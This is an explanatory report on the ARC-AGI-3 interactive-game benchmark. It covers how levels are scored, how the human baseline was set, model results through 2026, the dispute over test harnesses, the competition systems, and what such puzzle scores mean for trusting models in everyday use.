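| 3 | 20 | 80 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | – | Not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | – | Not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 1.6875 |

The game score is 1.6875 ÷ 15, or 11.25%, although the AI completed more than half of the levels. The final result is the average score across all games.

The game score also cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so an AI can't make up for missed levels by finishing easy ones quickly. In this example, the limit is 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. An AI that misses only the last of five levels can score at most 66.7%.

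The April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* contains a small inconsistency about the maximum score for a level. Its equation applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's published scoring rules both give the maximum as 115%.

The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, because a full test of a frontier model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The rule makes little difference to the scores, since a model that needed more actions than that would have earned less than 4% for the level.

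### Scores from March to May 2026

The foundation published two sets of scores for the models it tested at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the first set. The paper's April version has the second, calculated after the foundation made its human baseline less demanding.

| Model | Original scores, March | Revised scores, April |
|---|---|---|
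| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

GPT-5.4's score fell, even though an easier baseline should raise scores or leave them unchanged. Something else must have changed too, and the foundation may have run the model again. Claude Opus 4.6 also moved from third place to first, so the differences between these models mean very little. On 1 May, the foundation added GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, which is lower than Opus 4.6's score.

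A model that completes only the first level of a six-level game, matching the human baseline's efficiency, earns 1/21 of the points, or 4.8%. If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, a model could score 0.43% by doing this in about five games and scoring nothing in the rest, or by completing the first level of about 20 games at half the human efficiency. The average does not show which happened, but in either case the model hardly ever got past the tutorial level.

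The scores all come from the foundation's official harness, which OpenAI later criticised for discarding the models' reasoning. Models were already doing much better on the public games with other software. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, working as a coding agent, averaged 58.12% on the 25 public games and finished 15 of them. That result is not comparable with 0.43%, because the public games are easier and the researchers had built their system for ARC-AGI-3. But it shows that the model could follow the logic of many of the games under some conditions.

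Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the test, told Push to Talk that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would solve it, and that large laboratories would not succeed with money and computing power alone. He thought existing models could only repeat and recombine what they had memorised. His prediction proved wrong in September, when a commercial language model nearly solved the hidden games.

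### Three patterns of failure

ARC Prize's analysis of 160 replays from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 explains what went wrong much better than the scores do. The foundation wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding assistants to compare the models' reasoning with it, and had a person check the findings. It found three recurring patterns and said the most common was that a model made a correct local observation but never turned it into a general rule. It did not publish how often each pattern occurred.

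In the game cn04, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 saw what its actions did but misunderstood what they were for. The player has to fit shapes together by joining their endpoints. By move 23, the model had found that it could rotate a shape and then put it in place, which was the right approach. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by move 60 it was treating changes in the top row of the screen as a sign of progress. It scored 0%.

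In other runs, the models mistook a game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. ls20 has a map and a symbol to match, so a plan based on paddles and bricks could not work, and GPT-5.5 scored 0% on that game too. Kamradt had seen the same error in early tests, where models mistook games for Battleships or Pac-Man and could not correct the mistake.

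Models also won levels without working out the rules. In ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves even though it wrongly assumed that a click teleported the character it controlled. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model assumed that it had to click on each target to fill it, and never recovered.

The model's final score for ka59 was 2.04%. The game has seven levels, so the first is worth 1 ÷ 28 of the points, and the score implies that the human baseline for that level was about 28 moves. The model was therefore only moderately slower on that level than a typical successful player. Its performance on the first level alone would have suggested that it understood the game fairly well.

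A correct understanding of one level did not always carry over to the next either. In ar25, whose objects move in mirror image, the same model identified the mirroring by move 4 and beat the first level. On the second level, it found that the player could also move the mirror line. It then began reasoning from imaginary rules about punching holes and flipping shapes, and it scored 0.15%.

Claude Opus 4.7 usually found out what an action did sooner than GPT-5.5, but tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and named the right one more often, but tended not to commit to it. In the game ar25, it described the mirror effect but kept returning to the idea that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi.

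GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary tests, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs that encouraged the model to describe how it was interpreting the game. This weakens the comparison, because a model that has to keep explaining its interpretation may reconsider it more often. That could account for some of GPT-5.5's apparent indecision. The official score of 0.43% does not come from those runs.

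### How people learn the same games

Watching people play shows which of these habits are peculiar to models. Liu and colleagues asked paid volunteers to think aloud while playing the public games. The study covers 144 finished games from 64 people. The researchers matched the speech to the moves and used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the labelling, such as marking when a player first understood a rule. They checked 100 of those labels by hand and found 97 correct.

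People compared the games to familiar things in 25.7% of the human runs, about as often as models did in 119 later runs in which language models with custom harnesses finished a game (21.8%). One person playing bp35 mistook an object for a Mario-style teleport pipe, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. Making such comparisons is normal and often useful, so the models in the spring replays probably went wrong by holding on to mistaken ones.

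People also formed wrong beliefs about the rules. Liu and colleagues recorded 15 in the human runs, and players later corrected 11 of them (73%). Models corrected wrong beliefs at almost the same rate in their successful runs, 451 of 593 (76%). The models' total may be much higher partly because they write down explicit claims in notes and code, while a person may hold a wrong belief without mentioning it.

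People did not grasp the rules at once either. On average, they made about 91 moves between the first time a rule took effect and the first sign that they had understood it, compared with 24 for the models with harnesses. In lf52, one person repeatedly clicked on objects that ran along tracks before discovering that the arrow keys moved them. Again, the records probably make people seem slower than they were, because people did not voice every insight.

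People differed more clearly from models in how they explored. About 41% of people's information-seeking actions were attempts to see what would happen, with no particular theory in mind, compared with 11% of models'. In both groups, about half of these actions tested a definite hypothesis. People were also content with vaguer descriptions. In tu93, a maze game with enemies, one person noticed that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how many moves it lagged behind. A model playing the same game recorded another enemy's route as five exact row numbers and worked out that a round trip took eight moves.

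The study includes only people who finished their games, which is an important limit when comparing it with the failures of the spring. Anyone who finished must have recovered from any serious mistakes. The study leaves out people who kept to a wrong theory until they gave up, and ARC Prize's own tests suggest that many people did not finish.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported at launch: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. The 0.26% is an average across games and depends on the number of moves. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% means only that at least two testers had finished each game.

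Most attempts by individual people failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 14 April, gives the results for all 25 public games. Testers made 342 attempts and finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. These are the easiest and hardest games by that measure, with some from in between:

| Game | Attempts | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
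| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| ka59 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Only 6 of the 25 games were finished by more than half of the testers. The foundation's more careful statement, that five or more people typically finished a game, is accurate for the public set, where it holds for 16 games.

The 42% probably understates what these people could have done with more time. Testers had 90 minutes per session and were asked to stop a game after about 20. They earned an extra $5 for each game they finished, so they had reason to abandon a hard one and try the next. Across all the candidate games, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, against 8.1 minutes for a successful one, which suggests that many people gave up long before the limit. But the public games are easier than the hidden ones, so the share for the hidden games was probably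 lower. The foundation does not seem to have published that figure.

The human baseline also leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. At launch, it was the number of moves the second-best player took on each level. In April the foundation changed it to the median number of moves among players who completed the level, using the higher of the two middle values when the number of players was even. If four people complete a level in 10, 12, 18 and 30 moves, the old baseline is 12 and the new one is 18. A model that needs 36 moves gets 11% under the old rule and 25% under the new one.

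The foundation had found that the old baseline sometimes rewarded luck, because an early choice in one game could rule out the shortest solution before the player could know it. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who beat the baseline on nearly every level would not lose points overall for one slow level. The new baseline is fairer, but it still describes the typical person who succeeds. If only three of ten people complete a level, the AI has to match the middle one of those three.

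### A fairer comparison

A forum user, momom2, called the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a striking result. The user objected that the foundation had defined the human score as 100% without working out how the average person would do, and had squared the ratio of moves for no good reason. The accusation of p-hacking goes too far, since the foundation explained its scoring in detail and soon made it more lenient. But the objection to the comparison is sound, because the best results of a group of people should be compared with the best results of a group of models, and one model's average with one person's.

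Squaring the ratio, however, cannot explain the models' low scores. Testers stopped a model at five times the human baseline, so any level it completed earned at least 4% with squaring and at least 20% without. Removing the square could therefore multiply a score by at most five, which would raise Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.50% to at most 2.5%. Giving later levels more weight further reduces the scores of weak players. Even so, a model that completed only the tutorial levels, each at the human baseline, would have scored several per cent, and no model came close to that.

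OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games under the same formula. momom2 made a rougher estimate of between 40% and 80%, reading published graphs with an AI's help. OpenAI had a reason to show that people found the test hard too, but its figure is plausible because about 42% of attempts ended in a finished game and the rest earned partial credit for any levels completed.

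For the hidden games, only a rough lower estimate of people's average score is possible. At least two of about ten people had to finish each game. If exactly two did and everyone else scored nothing, the average would be about 20%, because those two would set the baseline. That is 40 times the best model's score in April. So the gap between models and ordinary people in the spring of 2026 was very large, although smaller than the foundation advertised.

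In the best single comparison, which uses the same public games and the same scoring formula for both sides, the average tester scored an estimated 48% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% under the official harness in July. The conditions still favoured people, who saw the games as pictures while the model read thousands of digits per move. People could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

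## July to December 2026: how frontier models came to solve those games

Between July and November 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games rose from 7.8% to 100%. The models improved, and the test software, or harness, also began to keep more information from earlier moves. ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

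| Date | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from ARC Prize's report on that model. The other figures come from ARC Prize's list of results, which does not include the harness used for each score. Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score, because its Standard score was much lower.

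GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% means it finished every level of all 55 games. It may still have been slow on some levels, because a fast level can make up for a slow one in the same game. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% before rounding, equivalent to losing about 3% of the points in a single game.

Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness alone, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, which is still very large. The choice of harness also changes the ranking, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading under the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leading under the Provider Adapter.

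### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed. The company examined some of the model's attempts and saw that it thought for a long time before each move and made little progress. OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the official harness.

The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. For example, the model might conclude at move 12 that a door opens only while a block rests on a switch, and decide to look for a second block. At move 13, it could see that it had pushed a block, along with any brief note it had written, but not the conclusion or the plan, so it had to work out the game again from the record of its moves.

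The harness also dropped the oldest messages from that record once it passed 175,000 characters. One view of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record had room for about 40 views. By move 60, the model would have lost the first 20 or so, which might include the experiments that showed what the controls do.

OpenAI changed two features, retained reasoning and compaction, to match the settings in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction replaces a long record with a summary, so an early discovery can remain available after the original messages are gone. The model did not get noticeably more room, because the new limit was 175,000 tokens and a grid takes about one token per character.

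OpenAI reported that with both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the game. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first. The published scores combine the two changes, so they do not show how much each contributed.

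The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first score is from the public games and the second is from the harder semi-private ones. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score was about 59% of its public score. If that ratio held with the new settings, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, less than Opus 5's score. Opus 5 might also have scored higher at maximum effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time for only one effort setting, the one below the maximum.

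### The dispute over a common harness

ARC Prize had deliberately chosen a plain harness, arguing that a shared interface lets people compare companies' models on equal terms. The harness gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. The foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

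OpenAI objected that nobody uses its models with their earlier reasoning deleted. It trains them to reason privately before acting and to keep that reasoning, and its products work the same way. A test that deletes the reasoning therefore measures the models under conditions OpenAI never intended.

Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

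The common harness may also have given the two companies' models different kinds of help. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether the foundation had accessed OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

The foundation had also changed the harness between its May and July tests. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a record of 1.5%, says the new prompt explicitly invited models to carry information forward. The foundation did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, so some of the rise from the spring scores of 0.5% or less may be due to the prompt.

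Since September, the foundation has published labeled results from both harnesses. The Standard harness better measures how well a model manages with only its own notes. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people use these models and to how the human testers played, with their memory intact.

### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, stated that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it leaves almost nothing to gain. That was true only under the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize ran the model at six settings for how much it should reason, and published the cost of each run:

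| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning effort raised scores a lot under the Standard harness but barely changed them under the Provider Adapter. Constantin stresses the top row, where Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

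That row also suggests which part of the Provider Adapter helped. If "none" really switched off the hidden reasoning, there was no hidden reasoning to keep between moves. The rise from 35.2% to 96.7% would then have come mostly from how the harness handled the game's history, including whatever the model had written openly.

In the Standard column, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because, with reasoning switched off, the model did its thinking in the visible text, which the harness could carry forward. With low effort, it may have moved that thinking into the hidden reasoning, which the harness threw away.

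Under the Provider Adapter, higher effort also cost less, probably because a model that reasons more before acting makes fewer moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game. The foundation had paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Symbolic notes and fewer moves

In the spring, the most common failure was that a model observed something correctly but never turned it into a general rule. Astra's notes show it doing so. While playing, it invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, how they affected each other and what it planned to do next. ARC Prize gives these examples from two games:

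| Astra's note | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Where to click to change the parts with colours 9 and 14, or to rotate |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | Three changes to the parts with colours 8 and 10, to make in that order |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | On turn 5, the player is at this position, carrying nothing and facing west |

Together, notes like these form a world model of the game. The foundation had seen other models write similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. This brevity is particularly useful under the Standard harness, where anything the model needs to remember must be in its notes.

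Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. If a mirror line lies at column m, an object at column x has its image at:

x′ = 2m − x

With the mirror at column 30, for example, an object at column 24 appears at column 36. If the mirror moves to column 32, the image moves to column 40. A player who knows this rule can plan for any position of the mirror. In the spring, Claude Opus 4.7 had gone wrong in the game ar25 once the mirror line could move.

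Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The foundation attributed the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan with less help.

Astra also needed few moves. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that a frontier model tends either to fail to understand a game or, once it understands the mechanics, to play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people, even after they began to finish the games.

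The move count does not measure the thinking between moves. Astra could reason for any length of time without losing points, while the human testers had limited time. Liu and colleagues also found that people often try an action just to see what happens, which uses up moves. So Astra learned more per move than people did, but the comparison does not show that it learned with less effort.

### Playing with code

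Astra modelled the games even more elaborately when it could write and run programs. The foundation tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of the teams that had helped to probe the benchmark for weaknesses. For each game, Astra wrote its own tools to read the board, track the game's state and search for a plan. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program to find a route. It later added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

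People had no such tools, so ARC Prize credits these results to the model and its software together. Programs can help even when a model has already worked out the rules, because a search program reliably tracks a patrol's position and the number of steps.

In July, outside researchers had shown that a different harness could greatly improve existing models' scores. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness in which the model decides which parts of the grid are objects and writes the game's rules as a program. The model then tests the program against everything that has happened so far and uses it to plan. If a prediction is wrong, the model revises the program.

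In August, Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, described a system called ARC-AGI-Arcade, in which agents learn from one another. An agent running GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels. The results for GPT-5.6 on the same 25 public games therefore cover almost the whole range:

| Set-up | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
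| Schema | 95.35% |
| ARC-AGI-Arcade | 100% |

The last two figures are less impressive than they look. Developers built both systems around these games, which Chollet's rule forbids on the official leaderboard, and could study the public games while they worked. When a game scored below 80, Schema also reran it with more effort and kept the better result. Even so, the researchers did not change the models' weights. In July, a model that had seemed barely able to play could work out nearly all of the public games when software made it write down its theories and test them.

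Bedi was more interested in a weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 96.42% after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This suggests that it could play well once it knew how a game worked, and that discovering the rules was the harder part. But the manuals might have contained complete solutions as well as the rules, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing what was in them.

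### The winning competition system

The Kaggle competition for ARC-AGI-3 was stricter than any of these tests. Entries had to run offline, as in the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The foundation did not award the $700,000 grand prize.

In June, the same team had won an interim prize with a system called The Duck. It used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run on the contest's computers. According to ARC Prize, The Duck treated each game as a programming problem. Its software stored the game's state as Python variables. The model wrote and ran short programs, took an action, looked at the result and continued. The model could view the board as a picture or text, or zoom in on one region.

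Like the harness that OpenAI criticised, The Duck deleted its oldest messages when the conversation grew long. Losing them may have mattered less here because the model could also keep information in its program.

Tufa Labs found that its hand-designed tools made the model play worse, and that letting the model improvise worked better. The third-placed team also had its best run with all the extra components switched off, including the option to propose several actions and have a judge choose between them. The team credited The Duck's gains to a better underlying model and its ability to use images.

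The winning system in December scored 72.56%, which shows that a system limited to the contest's computers could solve most of the hidden games within nine months of the launch. The score does not show what Qwen 3.6 27B can do, because the winning system may have differed a great deal from the June version. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the prize for the best paper. Their method gives a model a complete history of what it has seen and done and lets it search that history with code.

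### Models that stayed below 6%

Most of the smaller and open-weight models that the foundation tested in the autumn still scored close to zero. ARC Prize lists these results for October and November:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| 15 October | Meta's Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | 5.81% |
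| 19 October | Inception's Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| 5 November | Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |

These models are fairly good at grid puzzles but fail at the games. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-2, at 81.7% and 83.9%, but scored 2.55% and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. The games evidently require more than inferring a rule from examples that someone else has chosen. A model also has to decide what to try, remember the result and use it many moves later.

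Some of the gap may come from differences in harness, since the list does not show which harness each model used. If the weaker models used the Standard harness, their scores are most fairly compared with the frontier models' Standard scores. The lowest of these from the autumn was Gemini 4 Argon's 49.8%, which is still more than eight times DeepSeek's 5.81%.

The scoring also exaggerates differences in ability. Later levels carry extra weight, so a model that fails each game at the second level gets only a few per cent, while a slightly better model might get through several more levels and score far higher. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks a task as incorrect if a model did not produce a full output.

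Some models scored in between. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.0% in September. Three versions of xAI's Grok scored 0.32% in July, 2.11% in August and 10.05% in September. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved from 3.26% to 5.81% in about five weeks. So the weaker models were improving, but in November they scored roughly what the best models had scored in early July.

### Memory, practice and reasoning

Better memory explains a large part of the rise, but the models must have improved as well. Every frontier model with scores under both harnesses did better with the Provider Adapter, by 16 to 48 points. But Constantin's headline, that Astra's score came from the harness and not the model, goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol had retained reasoning and compaction in July and still scored only 38.3%, on easier games, while Astra had much the same help in September and scored 99.9%. Under the Standard harness, without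 that help, the best score rose from 7.8% to 81.2% in four months.

The models might have improved by training on similar games. The 25 public games had been available since March, and a developer could write thousands more in the same style. The foundation already suspected that models had overfitted to the two earlier ARC tests. Nobody outside the companies knows what the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 models were trained on.

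The most damaging possibility is that the semi-private games themselves leaked. OpenAI's servers had received them several times by September, under the usual agreement not to keep the data. Astra's Standard score is good evidence against a leak. Astra lost 37 points when the harness deleted its earlier reasoning, and a model that had memorised the solutions should have had little need for that reasoning.

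Practice on similar games is much harder to rule out. It could teach a model habits such as testing each key in turn, looking for a counter that shows the remaining moves, or expecting later levels to combine earlier rules. Those habits would help with any game in this format, even one with new rules. The semi-private games have different rules from the public ones, but they share the same grid, few controls and division into levels. People bring similar experience from other video games, although far less of it.

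After the Apple tests of 2025, Gary Marcus argued that reasoning models cannot reliably solve problems outside their training distribution. The foundation had designed its semi-private games to lie outside that distribution, and Astra solved essentially all of them. Taken at face value, this refutes Marcus's general claim. A defender could reply that heavy practice had widened the distribution until it covered the games, but this makes the claim very hard to test, since any success can then count as evidence that the training covered the problem.

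Astra's play is more consistent with reasoning about each game than with recall. Practice could not have taught it in advance which coordinates controlled a particular part in s5i5, or how the parts interacted. It had to discover this, write it down and plan with it, and it usually did so in fewer moves than a typical successful person. Practice may well have taught it this method. Chollet's definition would count such practice against its intelligence, but the rules of each game were still new to it.

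The July results support a similar explanation for the earlier failures. GPT-5.6 could work out most public games when its software had it write and test rules. Astra seems to need less of that support, since it wrote and used such rules in a plain harness.

### Closed games and plans for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone and a step change in what frontier models can do, but did not claim that Astra was an AGI. It had said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove a model was an AGI. Its main reservation is that the games are small, closed worlds. Each has a fixed goal and is deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same effect.

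Those conditions make learning easier. In a deterministic game, one careful experiment can show what a button does, but in a game involving chance, such as a card game, a player may need many trials to tell a bad decision from bad luck. With a fixed goal, a player also knows when to stop looking for a better plan. Astra did much worse that autumn at the hardest level of Slay the Spire, which depends partly on the draw of the cards, and at Minecraft, which is open-ended.

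The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. In September, the foundation said it was also considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system does so again.

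The organisers think frontier models can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. They point to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and say such work uses the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including planning, memory and exploration. The line between exhaustive work and invention is debatable, because proving something that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century may itself require new ideas.

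Invention will also be harder to score. In ARC-AGI-3, the software detects when a player has won, and the human baseline shows how many moves a good solution takes. A new idea cannot be checked against a known answer, so the designers will need another way to judge whether it is new and good.

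## What the results mean for trusting a model in ordinary use

People usually ask a chatbot to do things like explain a contract, plan a journey or find a deadline, rather than solve coloured grids, so puzzle scores bear on ordinary use only indirectly. Even so, two psychologists drew a lesson about everyday trust when frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026. By November the best score was 100%, which overturned part of their argument but did not affect the rest.

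### Son and Xu's "button-pushing explorers"

Son and Xu (2026) wrote *Button‑pushing explorers*, an essay for The Conversation, to explain how systems that produce polished essays and working code could fail at simple games. They study how to teach difficult concepts and had asked college students what they thought was going on inside AI. One student believed that someone at OpenAI or Anthropic read and approved every response. Another said, "It's magic." Other people attribute a model's output to reasoning or judgement, as they would a person's.

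Son and Xu believe today's agents are still "button-pushing explorers", like the neural networks that learned to play Atari games. Those networks pressed a button, registered what changed, and became more likely to repeat whatever earned points. This failed in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb ladders, dodge obstacles and fetch keys before earning anything. The networks improved greatly once researchers also rewarded them for reaching new places. Son and Xu say this improvement came from the same loop of acting, observing and adjusting, even though it looked like planning. They argue that people can often work out a new environment from a few observations, while today's agents must try many actions first.

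ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, so it tests that last claim directly, and by September GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than a typical successful player. In the think-aloud study, people were also more inclined than the models to press a button just to see what would happen. The Atari comparison was imprecise because those networks changed their weights over a great many attempts, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed while it plays.

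The warning about fluency still applies because it never depended on the scores. Well-written output is poor evidence of sound judgement, and a model that wins every game can still give someone the wrong date for an election. Son and Xu's advice to ask what shaped a system's behaviour also still applies. They give the example of rental software that landlords used to set prices, which led to price fixing that can be explained without supposing the software was greedy. Their description still fits many cheaper models fairly well, since several scored below 6% on the games that autumn.

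Their argument already had a weakness before the later scores revealed it. They drew a conclusion about everything else the systems do from failure at a task that looks easy, which would be reasonable if the player were a person but is not for these systems.

### How people generalise from one answer

Someone who watches a colleague solve a calculus problem can assume that the colleague can add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan found in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) that people make the same kind of inference about language models. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic.

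For most random pairs of questions, seeing how the model answered the first changed nobody's estimate of how it would do on the second. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, would probably not affect anyone's view of the model's arithmetic. Given the two questions and whether the model got the first one right, a program trained on the survey could predict fairly well which pairs would make people revise their estimates. The average chance of a revision it predicted was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A mistake on an easy question was especially likely to lower people's expectations on a hard one, which is also how Son and Xu reasoned about the games.

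The models of the time did not fit these expectations. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the positions of players in a football team but got an almost identically worded question wrong.

A more capable model can leave its user with more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has ten questions of each type. The user sees that the first model is limited, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets ten right answers. The second model seems good at mathematics, so the user gives it all 30 questions and gets wrong answers to the ten on single-variable calculus.

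The researchers also compared eight models by how well people's expectations matched their performance. GPT-4 came first when misplaced trust and misplaced doubt counted equally, and last when misplaced trust counted 99 times as much. The last-place result is weak evidence, because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the expectations were the program's predictions. The survey also showed people one answer at a time from an unnamed model, so it provides little evidence about someone who has used the same model every day for a year.

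A 2023 field experiment measured how such misjudgements can affect people's work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with access finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. The researchers chose another task because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. It combined a spreadsheet with interview notes that changed the meaning of the figures. On this task, consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

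GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current frontier model might well handle that task. But users of newer models could still face the consultants' difficulty, which was that they couldn't tell from a confident, well-organised answer that they had moved from a suitable task to an unsuitable one. Experience may not help, and Son and Xu worry that it makes matters worse, because every good answer feels like confirmation that the system understands. They present this as a teachers' concern, not a measured effect.

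### Jagged intelligence and the 15 puzzle

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher who co-wrote the tests with shuffled alphabets, explains in her June 2026 Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, why the habit misleads. One skill often predicts similar skills in people but often doesn't in AI systems, so a model can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same.

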